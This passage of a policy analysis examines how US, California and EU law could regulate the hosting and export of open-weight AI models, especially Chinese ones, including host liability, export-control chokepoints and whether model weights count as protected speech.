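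As of early December 2026, Americans may still download, host and use Chinese open-weight models, except where particular government bodies limit their own purchases and systems. Neither hosting liability nor a general disclosure requirement appears to have become law. On 2 December, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reported that the Business Software Alliance had asked Congress not to cut off access, citing lower costs across many industries.

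### Duties that already apply to hosts

California has gone further than the federal government in regulating hosts directly, though for a different purpose. AB 853, enacted in October 2025, applies to any website or app that lets Californians download the source code or weights of a generative AI system, free or for a fee. From 1 January 2027, such a host may not knowingly offer a system that does not put the disclosures required by California law in the content it generates. These disclosures are hidden marks in images, video and audio that identify the system and the time of creation.

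The definition clearly fits Hugging Face and Civitai, and probably fits a public container registry that stores models. The duty is meant to help people recognise synthetic media and has no bearing on whether a model can assist with a cyberattack. A text-only model seems to fall outside it in practice, because the required marks don't apply to text.

Even within those limits, hosts will find compliance hard to check. Developers often add the mark with a separate program that runs after the model has produced an image. The same weights may comply when run with one program but not with another, and a digest of the weights can't show which program a user will run. Because the law applies only to hosts that act knowingly, a host can probably wait to act until there are complaints or obvious signs, such as a model page advertising that the marks have been removed.

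European law splits responsibility between developers and hosts. The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, normally its developer. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. This threshold is a tenth of the one in 4E091, so it would cover the earlier example of a model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations. The provider of such a model must assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Publishing the weights doesn't remove these duties, although it exempts less powerful models from some paperwork.

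The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, and it can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For an open-weight model, the provider can do little more than delete its own repository. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that uploads a model to someone else's repository is the provider, so storing the files doesn't make Hugging Face responsible for testing them.

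Hosts come under the Digital Services Act instead. They are not liable for illegal content that a user has stored unless they know about it and fail to act quickly. They must give people a way to report illegal content, and they must explain removals to the uploader. Platforms must also handle appeals, though most companies with fewer than 50 employees are exempt from this duty. The Act forbids governments from imposing a general duty on hosts to monitor what users store.

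This system suits a model that is unlawful in itself, for example because it infringes copyright or because a national law bans tools for making sexual images of children. It is much less clear that a general-purpose model becomes "illegal content" because someone could use it to plan an attack. Until a court or regulator declares a model unlawful, a European host has no obvious duty to remove it, even if its staff are very worried about it.

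A US law that made hosts liable for Chinese models would depart further from existing practice. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects online services from liability for information that others provide, though not from federal criminal law. Congress could write an exception, but it would have to decide whether a host is liable only for models it knows about or for any covered model on its servers.

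That choice matters more than the size of the penalty. Suppose a host gains b dollars from keeping a model online, and faces a penalty of F dollars if the model turns out to be covered, which has probability p. Keeping the model pays only if

b > p × F.

If a host gains $10 from keeping a model and faces a $100,000 penalty if the model is covered, it should delete any model with more than a one in 10,000 chance of being covered. On a site with over 2 million models, many from hobbyists who never said which model they started from, that could remove a great deal of harmless work. A rule that penalizes only hosts that know a model is covered avoids this problem but gives hosts a reason not to check. A regulator could reduce both problems by publishing the digests of prohibited files and requiring hosts to check uploads against them. Hosts would then know exactly what they had to do, though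 altered copies would still get through.

### How far a ban on hosting could reach

MacCarthy would ban open models only if they fail a safety assessment, and he calls a general ban a terrible idea. His proposal relies on US law applying to Hugging Face and the large cloud companies. He compares the ban with laws against copyright infringement and child sexual abuse material, which governments keep even though some people break them.

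MacCarthy concedes that US law stops at the border. A US ban would not require Alibaba, for example, to remove anything from ModelScope, its own model host. He proposes cooperating with China on narrow, shared dangers such as biological weapons, using access to the American market as leverage. Without such an agreement, a ban mostly affects people who obey American law or need American servers. The House committees cite reports that whoever broke into several large South Korean banks in the autumn used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. Removing DeepSeek's models from American hosts would probably not have stopped an attacker who could get them elsewhere.

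Khawam takes a position between a ban and doing nothing, arguing that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. From the evidence so far, two seem plausible. One is the period before publication, when the weights are in few places and a licence requirement like 4E091 could still prevent a transfer. The other is the supply of chips, which the November rule now regulates, though chip controls help only with models too large to run on a home computer.

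Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes restrictions, arguing that a mix of open and proprietary models lets defensive tools spread widely, and that export controls have failed in their aims and caused serious unintended harms. The July break-in supports the point about defence, because Hugging Face turned to an open-weight model when commercial ones refused to analyse the attack. An exemption for security teams might preserve that benefit, but they would need to have the model already, since they can't wait for a licence during an emergency.

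An earlier article in Just Security objects that export controls on open models would end open access by forcing developers to check every user's identity, and would do little about misuse inside the United States. Both objections are correct for controls based on nationality, and they are a reason to base a rule on what a model can do instead.

The competition argument is strongest against a ban on all Chinese models. The House committees themselves found that American companies choose these models for price, performance and ease of customisation, and that the United States has no open-weight model that matches them. Under a broad ban, many small companies would have to pay more for a closed model or use a weaker open one. A ban on a few models that had failed a published test would burden companies far less, since most don't need a model that can write complete cyberattacks.

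Truth on the Market, which supports fewer export controls, and MacCarthy, who supports bans, both focus on the companies that provide access to models. This makes sense for the largest models because most people use them through cloud companies, which already know who pays them. A company that hosts downloadable model files knows much less about its users.

### Whether weights are speech

Any American law that requires a licence to publish weights, or forbids hosts from offering them, may conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that a licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way.

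The closest precedents concern computer code. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to publish encryption software. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the source code was speech and that the licensing system was unconstitutional. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules. In 2000, another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

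The case for treating weights as speech is weaker than the case for source code in one respect. People write and read code, whereas weights come from an automatic process, and nobody can read billions of numbers as a message. But researchers publish weights so that others can study them, and interpretability researchers draw conclusions directly from the numbers. A court could also find that weights are partly expressive and mostly functional.

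Treating model weights as speech would not necessarily defeat a restriction on distributing them. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a court accepted that a program for decrypting DVDs was speech, yet upheld an order against posting it online. Because the order targeted what the program did rather than any idea it expressed, it only had to serve a substantial government interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. A ban on one model that tests had shown could help with biological weapons might meet that standard, but a ban on every model from China would be harder to defend, since many of them are harmless and Americans have a right to receive information from abroad.

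The government would probably cite the Supreme Court's January 2025 TikTok decision, which upheld a law barring app stores and hosting companies from distributing the app unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court has therefore already accepted one duty on intermediaries to stop distributing foreign software. But the Court relied mainly on the risk that China would collect data from 170 million American users. A company that runs Qwen on its own servers sends no data to Alibaba, so the government would need a different justification, such as hidden flaws in the model or its usefulness to attackers.

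If weights count as speech, the procedure for restricting them matters as much as the purpose. Under *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, a licensing authority must decide quickly, and it must go to court itself if it wants to stop publication. For weights, a regulator could give the developer its reasons and order hosts to withhold files with specified digests for, say, 14 days. The order would expire automatically unless a judge extended it. The letter that Anthropic received in June included no reasons or time limit.
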